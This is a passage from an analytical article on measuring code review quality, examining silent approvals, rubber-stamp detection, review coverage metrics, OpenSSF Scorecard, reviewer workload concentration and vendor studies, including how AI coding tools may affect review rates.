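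Gön and colleagues also looked at two possible consequences. Pull requests without comments had significantly more late commits, meaning commits made after the reviewer's approval. Reviewers may have approved unfinished work without noticing. The difference could also come from timing, because a reviewer who has no comments can approve early, and any later work then falls after the approval, whereas in a commented review the author makes many of the fixes before it. Reopening an issue can suggest that the change didn't solve the problem, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often people reopened the associated issues. This is mildly reassuring, but developers reopen issues for many reasons, and a bad change can do harm without anyone reopening one.

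### When silence is the right response

Some changes give a reviewer little to comment on. Graphite analysed about six million pull requests merged between July 2023 and June 2024 and found that half of those written by people were under 50 lines. The reviewer may also have discussed the change elsewhere, as when Mara and Tomas settled one of his points on a call.

The reviewer may also have read everything carefully and found nothing wrong. *"LGTM" isn't automatically a bad code review comment (2024)*, a developer's blog post, argues that such a reviewer doesn't need to write anything more. Comments written to prove that somebody looked at the code waste the reviewer's time, and the author's time when they have to answer. Some projects discourage minor remarks. typescript-eslint's *Pull Requests*, a guide for a related JavaScript tool, asks reviewers not to nitpick about things that don't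 matter. A manager who set a target for comments would encourage such remarks.

Reviews that find nothing are common. In SmartBear's Cisco study, 61% of the sampled reviews found nothing. Videlov's *You are waiting for code review more than you should* reports that 64.3% of 2.34 million pull requests from 7,836 organisations merged without any code changes resulting from review. Some of those reviews were surely careless, but most changes by competent developers probably don't need correction.

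A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *u* be the share of approvals that reviewers give without reading the change, and *q* the share of properly read changes about which they have nothing to write. If unread approvals are always silent, the silent approval rate is

*S* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*q*, so *u* = (*S* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

Suppose a team's silent approval rate, *S*, is 60%. If the share of changes that careful reviewers have nothing to write about, *q*, is 30%, then reviewers approved 43% of the changes without reading them. If *q* is 50%, that figure is 20%, and if *q* is 60%, it is zero. Pull request data gives *S* but not *q*, so estimating the rate of rubber-stamping from silent approvals requires other evidence about *q*.

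### Reviewsaur's study of 261 repositories

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026*, published in August 2026, has the most detailed recent figures on silent approvals. Reviewsaur sells a product that gives reviewers a summary of each change and a short quiz about it, so it benefits if customers believe that reviewers don't read code. Its 2026 sample contains all 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 active public GitHub repositories, and it measured the same repositories in 2022 and 2019 where it could.

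Reviewsaur found that 62% of approvals were silent. That figure covers only approvals by people other than the author, and excludes trivial changes, documentation, dependency updates and bots' work. These exclusions remove many of the cases in which silence is plainly fine, which makes the 62% more worrying than an unfiltered figure would be. Reviewsaur accepts that some reviewers discussed the code in places its data doesn't cover. It claims only that silent approvals leave "no evidence" that anyone engaged, not that the reviewers didn't read the code. Even that is too strong if the count includes approvals like Tomas's, where the evidence is in an earlier review of the same pull request. Graphite's breakdown suggests that such cases are common.

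The study also reports results on size, speed and concentration:

| Subject | Reviewsaur's result |
| --- | --- |
| Typical pull request | 85 changed lines in 2022, 124 in 2026, after little change before 2022 |
| Code per author | Up 40% since 2022 |
| Attention per line | Four times lower above 1,000 lines than for mid-sized changes |
| Approvals faster than anyone could read the change | 509 |
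| Approvals from one person | 40% in a typical repository |
| Lines handled by the busiest reviewer | Up 47% since 2022, flat from 2019 to 2022 |
| Merged pull requests with a request for changes | 1 in 23 |
| Merged pull requests with no approval, in team repositories | 1 in 3 |
| Team size with the worst review results | 5 to 14 developers |

The drop in attention per line is weak evidence that people skim large changes, because dividing by size produces much of the drop automatically. The 509 very fast approvals are better evidence of individual rubber stamps, even if some have innocent explanations. But there is only one for every 153 merged pull requests, and the count misses anyone who approved later without looking, so we can infer very little from it about how many of the silent approvals were careless.

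The busiest reviewer's 47% increase is close to the 46% growth in the size of the typical pull request, so these reviewers may be approving about as many pull requests as before, each of them larger. Reviewsaur also found that teams had added approvers and that the average reviewer's load had stayed level, so the extra lines went disproportionately to the people who were already busiest.

### Two versions of the change since 2019

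Reviewsaur's main finding is that silent approvals became more common after 2022 but not before. It comes from a panel of 41 repositories that were active and had enough eligible pull requests in all three periods. The study reports both a level for each year and a paired change, which compares each repository with its own past:

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent approvals in the panel | 56.6% | 50% | 63.8% |
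| Difference from the previous level | | −6.6 points | +13.8 points |
| Reported paired change | | −0.8 points | +8.4 points |

The two sets of changes probably differ because at least some of the figures are medians. If they were all simple averages over the same 41 repositories, the difference between two levels would equal the average paired change. Suppose three repositories had silent approval rates of 30%, 57% and 80% in 2019, and 29%, 50% and 80% in 2022. The median falls seven points, from 57% to 50%, but the individual changes are −1, −7 and 0 points, so the median change is only −1. Pooling all approvals to calculate the levels could have a similar effect, since repositories with many approvals would count for more.

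The paired figure is the better measure of whether a typical repository changed. It supports Reviewsaur's description of a flat period followed by a rise, but shows a much smaller rise than the 13.8 points in the chart of yearly levels. If we rely on the yearly levels instead, silence fell before 2022, and about half of the later increase was a return to the 2019 level. Reviewsaur's summary gives the increase since 2022 as 8.5 points, probably because it includes repositories that qualified in 2022 and 2026 but not in 2019.

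Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 8.4-point change. Reviewsaur required at least 30 eligible pull requests per repository in each period. With 30 pull requests, one approval each and a rate near 50%, the change in a single repository would have a standard deviation of about 13 points from random variation, but the median change across 41 repositories would have one of about 2.5. Real differences between repositories add to that uncertainty. The panel is also small and unusual, since it includes only 16% of the full sample and every repository in it stayed active for seven years.

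### Did AI cause the rise?

Reviewsaur attributes the rise in silent approvals to AI mainly because of when it happened. Its original plan was to compare repositories that used AI with others that didn't, but 87% of eligible repositories contained files for AI tools, and assistants inside a code editor leave no trace in pull request data. Reviewsaur concludes that public GitHub no longer offers a control group, and instead uses the period from 2019 to 2022 as a placebo test. If review had been deteriorating regardless of AI, silent approvals should have become more common in that period too.

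The placebo test is evidence against a slow decline that began before 2019, but it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed between 2022 and 2026. For example, if a repository with 100 approvals, 50 of them silent, starts to require an approval before every merge, and this adds 40 purely formal, silent approvals, the silent approval rate rises from 50% to 64%, even though everyone reviews the original 100 changes as before. Better automatic checks would also leave reviewers with less to comment on. In the earlier formula, if one in five approvals was unread throughout, a rise in *q* from 38% to 55% would raise *S* from 50% to 63.8%.

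Holding the repositories fixed prevents a change in which repositories are sampled from looking like a trend. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), a report by another review-tool vendor, found that the median pull request on its platform grew from 73 to 157 lines between January 2025 and May 2026, while the median time to merge fell from 18.9 hours to 1.7. Both trends disappeared when Kodus followed the same 24 teams, because the changes came from new customers. Reviewsaur's panel rules out this effect between repositories but not within them, because a project can have largely different reviewers in 2022 and 2026.

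AI could also have raised the rate in more than one way. Reviewsaur attributes the increase to there being more code to read, and other companies' data partly support this. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in an analysis by DX, an engineering analytics company. But if overload were the only cause, the rate of silent approvals should have risen most where code per reviewer grew most. Testing for that pattern would be stronger evidence than the timing of the increase.

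Another possibility is that people have handed the commenting to AI reviewers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by the review vendor CodeRabbit, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The Pulse* reports anecdotes of developers who simply approve a change if the AI review has no real comments. This habit would raise the silent approval rate even if nobody had more code to review.

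Some teams want less human review. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write that once automated reviews were thorough and covered most changes, their team at Anthropic began looking for the minimum human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. More silent approvals on such a team could mean the policy was working. AI plausibly contributed to the rise in silent approvals in Reviewsaur's panel, but the study doesn't show how much, or whether the rise reflects worse review.

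### What comments contain

A high comment density does not guarantee a close review either. Yang and colleagues, summarising two earlier studies, report that roughly 75% of review comments concern maintainability (readability, naming and structure), with functional defects making up much of the rest. Maintainability comments can be valuable, such as when a reviewer notices that a change duplicates existing code, but a reviewer can write others in a few seconds without understanding what the code does.

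Comments also vary in how useful they are to the author. In *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) manually examined comments from open-source projects in nine programming languages and found that 28.8% fell short in relevance, informativeness or expression, most often in informativeness. In one example, a reviewer wrote "please revert this change" without giving a reason. That reviewer may have understood the code well, so unclear comments are better evidence of poor communication than of shallow reading.

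Yang and colleagues' own study shows that counting comments per pull request can hide the fact that reviewers didn't comment on a particular file. They collected 2,870 pull requests that changed agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a repository. Most of these pull requests changed other files too. Reviewers other than the author had left usable comments on about 75% of them, but in 949 cases none of the comments concerned the instruction file. Only 27.6% of the pull requests received a comment that raised a real concern about it. The reviewers in those 949 cases may have examined the rest of the change closely, so the finding applies only to this kind of file.

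The researchers also hand-coded 4,789 comments from the pull requests where someone discussed the instruction file. A third were hollow, meaning they mentioned the file without evaluating it. Sign-offs like "LGTM" made up 18.9% of the human comments. A larger share of the AI reviewers' comments were hollow, mostly because they summarized the change, so analysts need to separate AI comments from human ones before calculating comment density.

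Classifying comments by content is more informative than counting them, but it used to require a lot of manual labelling. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification*, investigated whether language models could classify comments without large labelled datasets. Chen and colleagues built a classifier for comment clarity and reached a balanced accuracy of 73%, where guessing would give 50%. That may be good enough to compare large groups of comments, but it is too error-prone for judging individual reviewers. Comment classifiers also can't assess silent approvals, because there are no comments to classify.

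## Who reviewed, how often they objected, and how approvals are shared out

A careful reviewer can give a silent approval, but it is harder to explain a reviewer who approves everything from one colleague for a year without ever objecting. Several measures therefore look at many pull requests together and at the people who approved them. Each has at least one innocent explanation:

| Measure | Formula | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
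| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review coverage | Merged pull requests with a review ÷ all merged pull requests | People merge code that nobody else examined | The project has only one developer |
| Distinct reviewers | Number of people who reviewed a pull request, or a repository over some period | The same person checks everything | The team is small |
| Independent review rate | Merged pull requests with an approval from someone not responsible for the change ÷ all merged pull requests | Developers approve their own work, perhaps through a second account | Two people wrote the code together |
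| Change-request rate | Pull requests on which a reviewer requested changes ÷ reviewed pull requests | Reviewers accept whatever they get | Authors settle problems beforehand |
| Approvals per reviewer per day | One person's approvals ÷ days on which they approved anything | The reviewer clears a queue without reading | Most were routine dependency updates |
| Concentration | The busiest reviewer's approvals ÷ all approvals | One overloaded person signs off everything | That person knows the code best |
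| Repeated pairs | Approvals an author got from their most frequent reviewer ÷ all approvals they got | Two colleagues wave each other's work through | Nobody else knows that part of the code |
| Approval run | Number of consecutive approvals by one reviewer without a change request | The reviewer has stopped looking | The changes were simple |

GitHub identifies accounts rather than people, so an analyst measuring reviewer independence will count one person with two accounts as two people. If an agent wrote the change, it's also debatable whether the person who gave it the task counts as an independent reviewer.

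### How the denominator decides coverage

Mara's team merged five pull requests in the example week, and reviewers submitted something on four of them, so coverage was 80%. If a review has to contain some text, coverage falls to 60%. Measured by changed lines, coverage is 90%, because the unreviewed pull request had only 100 of the 1,000 lines. If the team had also pushed 800 lines to the main branch without a pull request, coverage by lines would drop to 50%, while coverage by pull requests would stay at 80%.

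In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) measured review coverage as a share of all changed lines, including those from direct pushes. Their tool, Depdive, compares two successive releases of a package, traces each changed line to a commit, and checks for evidence that someone reviewed that commit. Across 24,610 updates of heavily downloaded packages, the median coverage was 27.2%. Only 11% had full coverage, and 36.5% had none. The researchers suggest that maintainers review code from outsiders but often not their own. Some of the gaps looked harmless, such as changes to documentation or commits that a maintainer had copied from another branch where a colleague had already reviewed them.

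A study of pull requests alone can miss a lot of code. Golzadeh, Decan and Mens (2019) collected 9,954 GitHub repositories of Rust packages for *On the Effect of Discussions on Pull Request Decisions*, and 5,210 of them had no pull requests. In the rest, 42.4% of pull requests had at least two participants in the discussion. Some of those participants were bots, which the researchers didn't remove.

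Filtering by popularity doesn't settle the matter either. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied agent-authored pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars, which should exclude most personal projects. Of the 6,819 that developers had merged, 1,501 (22%) had review comments. Using comments as evidence of review misses silent approvals and counts comments by bots. The researchers removed comments by bots, agents and people outside their sample, along with bare acknowledgements and some others, which left 2,735 of the 9,403 comments.

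### The analysis of 802,979 merged pull requests

CodePulse, which sells engineering analytics, published an analysis of pull requests from GitHub Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub. Its press release, *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%* (2026), reports that authors merged 71% of the pull requests themselves, up from 68% in 2024. Only 14.6% had any formal review, meaning at least one approval, change request or review comment. Among pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, 90% had no formal review.

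Ash's *What I learned analyzing 800K GitHub pull requests* describes the 71% as code that ships "without a second pair of eyes". But if the figure only compares the author with the person who merged, it can include reviewed pull requests like Mara's, which she merged herself after Tomas had reviewed it twice. The *Self Merge Rates* definition from CHAOSS, a project that develops health metrics for open-source communities, avoids this problem by counting only pull requests that the author merged without a review.

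The bigger problem is that the population is all of public GitHub. The sample has 262,212 repositories but only 191,099 developers, and about three pull requests per repository. Many repositories probably have only one active developer, who has nobody to ask for a review. Ash acknowledges that solo projects exist but includes them in the headline figure.

Bots, which opened 15.5% of pull requests in October 2025, also complicate the figure. When a person merges a bot's update without a formal review, coverage falls, but so does the self-merge rate, because the author and the merger differ. The self-merge rate can therefore change with the share of pull requests that bots open, even if people's behavior stays the same. Suppose the 71% includes bots' pull requests and people merged all of them. Authors then merged 84% of the human pull requests themselves. If people had behaved the same way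 in 2024 but bots had opened 19% of pull requests, the overall self-merge rate would have been 68%, which is what CodePulse reports for that year.

The figure includes only some direct merges. A pull request that a developer opens and merges a minute later, perhaps just to run the automatic tests, counts as unreviewed, but changes pushed to the main branch without a pull request aren't counted.

An invented sample of 100 merged pull requests, with totals close to the published ones, shows how much the population could matter:

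| Group | Merged | Self-merged | Reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-person repositories | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Bots' pull requests in team repositories | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| People's pull requests in team repositories | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 71 (71%) | 15 (15%) |
| Without one-person repositories | 40 | 11 (28%) | 15 (38%) |
| Without bots either | 25 | 11 (44%) | 14 (56%) |

The headline changes from "15% of pull requests get a review" to "most do", though the behavior in the sample is the same. Other splits also fit the published totals. If one-person repositories had only 20 of the 100 pull requests, excluding them would give a self-merge rate of 64% and review coverage of 19%. We therefore can't tell from the totals how often teams review their code.

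The comparison with AI companies' own projects has the same problem. CodePulse reports that 86% of pull requests to Google's Gemini CLI received a formal review, six times the GitHub average, as did 53% of those to OpenAI's Codex. But these are staffed projects, while the GitHub average includes hobby projects where review is impossible.

The analysis also found 0.98 review comments per 100 lines on pull requests under ten lines, compared with 0.05 on those of 1,000 lines or more. Ash interprets this as 20 times less scrutiny per line. If these are pooled rates, a nine-line pull request gets 0.09 comments on average and a 1,000-line one gets 0.5, over five times as many.

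A better denominator would contain only repositories where review was possible. Graphite's *State of code review 2024* (2024) restricts its sample to organisations with at least two active committers, who merge a median of one pull request a week. That removes most solo work, although two people in one organisation may still work on separate repositories. Analysts should base such a filter on who writes code, because dropping every repository without reviews would also remove teams that never review anything, which would automatically raise coverage.

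### OpenSSF Scorecard's Code-Review check

Scorecard is an automated tool from OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation, that rates projects from 0 to 10 on security practices. Its Code-Review check examines roughly the last 30 commits. According to OpenSSF's documentation, a change passes if it was approved on GitHub or if someone other than its author merged it, which is called implicit review. The check also recognises reviews recorded by two other systems, Prow and Gerrit. Reviews by bots, including AI systems, don't count because they don't ensure that a second person understands the change. If bots made all the recent changes, the check returns no score.

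The implicit review rule came from an OpenSSF developer discussion, *Improve code review check to account for diff author-committer usecase*. The check was failing Protobuf, a widely used data-format library, because its maintainers often merged other people's work without pressing "Approve". One participant thought penalising this was unfair. Another, from the Envoy project, replied that Envoy requires approvals even for tiny fixes, and suggested reporting the two kinds of evidence separately.

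Review coverage depends heavily on what counts as a review. Imtiaz and Williams adapted Scorecard's tests for Depdive, and of the 110,657 commits that passed, only 60.1% had a review on GitHub. Another 31.5% passed because someone else had merged the pull request, and 8.4% because the commit's author and committer were different accounts. If people other than the author merged 29% of the GitHub Archive pull requests, counting those merges as implicit reviews would put coverage between 29% and 44%, before excluding bots, compared with 14.6% for formal review.

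The scoring isn't entirely clear from the documentation. In one version, a project loses seven points for a single unreviewed human change and ten for several, but published scores look proportional to the share of changes approved. An August 2025 scan listed on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, found approvals on two of six changes and gave a score of 3, where the documented rule would give 0.

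The share of changes that were reviewed also depends on the denominator, because Scorecard counts commits from the same review as one change. In OpenSSF's *BUG: Code-Review missing review markers*, a developer gives the example of four commits, two from one review and two with no review. Half of the commits had a review, but Scorecard counts three changes, one of them reviewed. The bug concerned FreeBSD, whose commit messages link to reviews on Phabricator. Scorecard parsed the links incorrectly and grouped unrelated reviews as one, which lowered the score. With a proposed fix, it found reviews for 16 of 29 changes and gave FreeBSD a score of 5.

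Scorecard can't measure review depth, because it counts an approval given ten seconds after a pull request opens the same as one given after an hour's reading. The check can also fail projects that do review. At Airbyte, authors merged 136 of 152 human-authored pull requests themselves without an approval, so at most 11% of the 152 would pass, however much colleagues had commented. OpenSSF itself warns that reviewers may miss problems, collude with a malicious author, or be the same person using a second account, and that one-person projects can't meet the requirement. Hipcheck, a similar tool from the research organisation MITRE, checks what share of pull requests had at least one review before merging, and misses projects that review code outside GitHub's review feature.

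### Why a low objection rate is ambiguous

A reviewer who never objects may not be reading the code. In Reviewsaur's sample, only one in 23 merged pull requests had a request for changes. This rate doesn't capture every objection, because some reviewers object in ordinary comments and never select "Request changes", and a simple count of review states misses change requests that were dismissed. A reviewer's rate also depends on whether it is calculated per verdict or per pull request. Tomas objected to Mara's change and then approved the fix, so half of his verdicts were objections, but he objected to 100% of the pull requests he reviewed.

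Even a perfect count would be hard to interpret. Let *d* be the share of submitted changes that have a problem worth raising, and *s* the chance that the reviewer notices it and formally objects. Ignoring mistaken objections, the change-request rate is *d* × *s*, and pull request data gives only this product. A rate of 4% could come from a team with good authors, where 5% of changes have problems and reviewers object to 80% of those, or from a team with lax reviewers, where 40% have problems and reviewers object to 10%.

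Early discussion also lowers *d*. If Mara and Tomas agree on a design before she writes the code, or he comments on a draft, many of his objections will never become change requests. A team that does this well could have a lower objection rate than one whose reviewers first see the work in the pull request.

Reviewers' standards vary too. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers from three projects to judge code written by AI. As a baseline, the maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A difference of a few points between two reviewers' objection rates may therefore be weak evidence of how closely either of them reads.

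### Reviewer workload and concentration

Large projects depend heavily on a small share of their reviewers. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, studied more than 80,000 reviewed pull requests from Rust, Kubernetes and three Microsoft-led projects. In each project, the busiest 20% of reviewers did between 75% and 84% of the reviews. An average number of reviews per person would hide this, since most people do far fewer than the average.

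The busiest reviewer's share is easy to calculate but depends on team size. Two people who split the work evenly each give 50% of the approvals, more than the 40% that Reviewsaur found in a typical repository. Hajari and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics. An analyst sorts reviewers from least to most active and plots the cumulative share of reviews against the cumulative share of reviewers. The coefficient is the area between this curve and the straight line of perfect equality, divided by the total area under the line. It is 0 for the evenly split pair and 0.45 for four reviewers who give 7, 1, 1 and 1 approvals. The analyst has to decide whether to include people who could have reviewed but never did, because each one raises the coefficient. Very active bots can also distort it, so Hajari and colleagues identified and excluded them.

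Concentrating reviews has benefits because the busiest reviewers are often the ones who know the code. Hajari and colleagues simulated reassigning some of these reviewers' work. Sending reviews to the people who would learn the most from them reduced the Gini coefficient by 20% on average, but also reduced reviewers' familiarity with the files by 41%. A more selective method spread knowledge only when too few people knew a file, and otherwise picked experts with few open reviews. It reduced the coefficient by 12% and raised familiarity by 3%. Rigby and colleagues note that differences in skill will always skew the workload, and that Ericsson tried to balance it but reversed the change. High concentration is better evidence that one person may be overloaded than that their approvals are careless.

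Approvals per day are more useful for detecting overload because they limit how much time the reviewer could have spent on each one. Someone who approves 60 pull requests in an eight-hour day has at most eight minutes for each on average, even if they do nothing else. At 124 lines each, the typical size in Reviewsaur's 2026 sample, that is at least 930 lines an hour. Leaving a pull request open overnight increases its time to approval but doesn't affect this rate. The limit doesn't hold if the reviewer read the code on earlier days, and it means little if most of the 60 were one-line version updates.

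### Repeated pairs and long runs of approvals

In a team of five that shares reviews evenly, each author gets 25% of their approvals from each colleague. If 90% of Mara's approvals come from Tomas and 90% of his come from her, they may have agreed to approve each other's changes, or they may be the only two people who understand the billing code. Software may also have paired them. The Pragmatic Engineer describes an internal tool at Uber, Code Inbox, that assigns reviewers automatically.

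Comparing how a reviewer treats different authors is more informative. Suppose Tomas requests changes on 20% of other people's pull requests but has approved Mara's last 30 without an objection. If he were as likely to request changes on hers, and each review were independent, the probability of this would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but Mara may write better code than the others.

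The same calculation shows why a long run of approvals isn't suspicious in itself. A reviewer who objects to one in 23 pull requests has an 11% chance of approving any given 50 in a row, so in a company with 100 such reviewers, about 11 would have approved their last 50. Long runs are even more likely to turn up by chance when you search a long history for the longest one. Even a reviewer who objects 20% of the time has roughly a one in five chance of approving at least 30 in a row at some point in 1,000 reviews. Real runs will also be longer than this model predicts, because similar changes tend to arrive together, such as a week of small fixes before a release.

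## Combining signals into a rubber-stamp detector

Flagging quick approvals catches only reviewers who respond at once, while flagging approvals without comments also catches careful reviewers who had nothing to add. A detector combines such signals and flags an approval only when several are present. Its results depend heavily on which approvals the analyst includes, so building one starts with choosing the data.

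### Choosing the approvals

A rubber stamp requires a second person, so the analyst should keep only merged pull requests from repositories where at least two people are active. Doğan and Tüzün (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, also kept only merged changes when they searched eight open-source projects for bad review habits. They checked developers' names by hand to find bots, then removed the bots' reviews and records involving deleted accounts. They also removed changes with a line count of zero, which were commits copied from another branch. About a fifth of their 283,354 records failed at least one of these tests.

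Comments need a filter too. Span's *Comments Received / PR Report* (2026) describes a metric that excludes comments by the author, bots and coding agents. Archgate's *Sentry PR Review Friction* examined 60 heavily discussed pull requests from the error-tracking company Sentry and found that bots had written 361 of the 965 comments.

Analysts often also exclude documentation, dependency updates and generated files, because approving these quickly is usually reasonable. But a team that relies on review to keep out malicious code should include dependency updates, since they bring in code that nobody on the team wrote.

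A sensible approval to judge is the last one that was still valid at the merge and came from someone other than the author. The analyst should count only the lines that were new to that reviewer, and measure review time from when those lines became available. Commit dates only approximate that moment, because Git records when a developer made a commit, not when they pushed it.

### The rule and four pull requests

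With those choices made, the rule itself is short:

```
for each merged pull request PR:
    skip PR if a bot opened it, or if fewer than two people
        are active in the repository
    skip PR if it changes only documentation, dependency
        versions or generated files

    approval = last valid approval before the merge by a
               person other than the author
    if there is none: count PR as unapproved, go to the next PR

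    reviewer = the person who gave the approval
    seen     = last revision this reviewer had already
               reviewed, if any
    lines    = hand-written lines that changed since "seen"
               (all hand-written lines if there is no "seen")
    start    = time when those lines became available
    minutes  = time from start to approval
    rate     = 60 * lines / minutes
    silent   = reviewer wrote nothing on PR up to the approval
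               except stock phrases such as "LGTM"

    flag the approval if silent and lines >= 50 and rate > 1000
```

The two numbers in the last line are starting points. SmartBear suspected that reviewers who exceed 1,000 lines an hour aren't looking at the code. The 50-line minimum excludes very small changes, which a competent reviewer can read in a minute or two. In a repository that requires two approvals, the analyst can run the rule on both and flag the pull request only if both fail, since the second reviewer may reasonably rely on the first.

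Here is the rule applied to four pull requests from Mara's team, with what actually happened in the last column:

| Pull request | New lines | Minutes | Lines per hour | Reviewer's text | Flag | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund feature | 420 | 5 | 5,040 | None | Yes | Tomas didn't read it |
| Mara's billing change | 30 | 32 | 56 | Two comments and a summary, earlier | No | Tomas checked the fix |
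| Currency converter | 300 | 4 | 4,500 | "LGTM" | Yes | The reviewer had helped to write it |
| Export tool | 500 | 1,020 | 29 | None | No | The reviewer skimmed it the next morning |

The rule classifies the first two correctly. It clears the billing change because it counts only the 30 new lines and includes Tomas's earlier comments.

The currency converter is a false alarm. The analyst could have avoided it only if the author had named the reviewer as a co-author in the commit message. The export tool is a miss, and lowering the speed limit won't fix it. A limit low enough to catch a review at 29 lines an hour would flag nearly every silent approval of more than 50 lines, including those by reviewers who spent the whole morning on the code.

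Any way of combining signals trades false alarms against misses. Suppose 90% of superficial approvals and 50% of careful ones have no comments, while 40% of superficial approvals and 5% of careful ones are fast. If the two signals were independent within each group, a rule that requires both would catch 36% of the superficial approvals and wrongly flag 2.5% of the careful ones. A rule that requires either would catch 94% and wrongly flag 52.5%. But real signals aren't independent. An easy change takes little time to check and leaves little to comment on, so a careful review of it will often be both fast and silent. Requiring both signals therefore removes fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent.

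### Thresholds and the seven review smells

Doğan and Tüzün's study is the most thorough attempt to turn bad review habits into rules that a program can apply. They collected bad practices from 20 academic sources and 19 others, such as blog posts and project guidelines, and grouped them into seven "smells", a programming term for signs of a possible problem. Next, they surveyed 32 practitioners, who averaged 11.7 years of reviewing experience, and interviewed three of them at length. They then searched for the smells in 226,292 reviews from Qt, Eclipse, Wireshark, LibreOffice, GitHub Desktop, Visual Studio Code, TensorFlow and Django, and found at least one in 72.2% of the reviews.

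That figure is easy to misread as a measure of careless reviewing, so it helps to see what went into it:

| Smell | Rule | Affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of review | Nobody except the author reviewed the change | 35.2% of reviews |
| Missing context | No linked issue, and no description beyond the title | 32.8% |
| Sleeping review | More than 48 hours from creation to completion | 24.0% |
| Large changeset | More than 500 changed lines | 6.7% |
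| Ping-pong | More than three rounds between author and reviewer | 5.5% |
| Review buddies | One person reviewed at least half of an author's changes (authors with 50 or more contributions) | 27.8% of these authors |
| LGTM review | Not measured | |

The LGTM review, which corresponds to a rubber stamp, is the only one of the seven smells that the researchers did not measure. All 32 practitioners agreed with its definition, a lax review followed by direct approval, and 31 rated it at least 3 out of 5 for importance. But they doubted that anyone could detect it accurately. One interviewee pointed out that reviewers sometimes find nothing wrong and approve at once, which a program would count as a smell. Tüzün later returned to the problem with Gön and Yetistiren in a study of comment-free reviews.

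The review buddies smell describes authors rather than individual reviews, so Doğan and Tüzün reported it separately, and the 72.2% combines only the top five rows. Two of those, missing context and large changesets, concern what the author submitted. A sleeping review is nearly the opposite of a hasty one, and a change with no review has no approval to judge. A project could therefore have a rate of 72% with no rubber stamps. It could also have a rate of zero even if every approval were a rubber stamp.

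The thresholds came mostly from the survey. Of the 32 practitioners, 28 thought a change should not exceed 500 lines, and 29 thought a review should not take longer than two days. The researchers raised their limit for a sleeping review from 24 hours to 48 based on the responses. These thresholds are reasonable team rules because they reflect what experienced developers consider acceptable, but the survey provides no evidence that review gets worse past 500 lines. The respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks, and most worked at large multinationals. Doğan and Tüzün advise practitioners to choose thresholds that suit their own projects.

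A project's review rules can matter more than the threshold. In LibreOffice, 60.4% of changes had no reviewer other than the author, compared with 4.0% in Qt. Qt's guidelines forbid developers from approving their own changes, while LibreOffice's let core developers do so to show that no review is needed. Applying one threshold to both projects would mainly detect this difference in policy.

Setting a threshold for a rubber-stamp detector requires examples of approvals known to be superficial or careful. The analyst tries several thresholds on these examples and picks the one with an acceptable balance of false alarms and misses. The analyst should then measure error rates on a second set of examples, because a threshold tuned to one set will look more accurate on that set than it is.

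### Labelling a sample by hand

For *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review*, Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues labelled 100 reviews by hand, chosen at random from 2011 to 2019 in OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project. Three researchers read each discussion and the code under review, looking for signs of five anti-patterns (common but ineffective practices). They found a "shallow review" in 14 of the 100. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%.

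They define a shallow review differently from a rubber stamp. The definition covers comments that are unclear, irrelevant to the author, or only about small matters such as spacing and variable names, as well as a lack of inline comments on a complex change. A reviewer who leaves 20 remarks about formatting has given a shallow review, but a rule that flags only reviews without comments would miss it. To catch such cases, an analyst has to classify comments by content.

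The researchers' labels were fairly consistent. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.81 for shallow reviews. It was 1.0 for low participation, which requires less judgement. The raters could still agree on a wrong label, because all three read the same public record. If a reviewer spent an hour on the code and wrote nothing, all three could label the review shallow.

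This creates a circularity when an analyst uses such labels to test a detector. If the raters treat missing comments as a symptom, and the detector does too, the two will agree even when both are wrong. There are a few ways to reduce the problem:

- Hide the comments and timestamps from the raters, and ask them only whether the code contained something that a careful reviewer should have raised.
- Ask the reviewers themselves within a day or two, with a promise that managers won't see the answers.
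- Use viewing time as the label, if the company collects it as Meta does.

None of these is perfect. In particular, the first identifies missed problems rather than missing attention, and careful reviewers miss problems too.

The sample must also include approvals that the detector did not flag, so that an analyst can estimate how many superficial approvals it missed. Checking only the flagged approvals, which teams are tempted to do because they are few and interesting, gives only the share of flags that are right.

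Labelling is slow. Chouchen and colleagues needed 5 to 25 minutes to inspect one review for one anti-pattern. At that speed, three people each labelling 200 approvals would spend 50 to 250 hours in total.

### Vendors' rubber-stamp rates

Several companies that sell engineering analytics offer a ready-made rate. Waydev, minware and Larridin disclose different amounts about theirs:

| Vendor | What counts | Unit | Left open |
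| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waydev | "Very quick, superficial reviews" | Pull requests | How quick, and what makes a review superficial |
| minware | Reviews with comments or questions count as substantive, bare approvals don't | Developer days | How it treats trivial comments such as "LGTM" |
| Larridin | Approvals that are unusually quick or show limited evidence of inspection | Apparently pull requests | Cut-offs, and which pull requests it includes |

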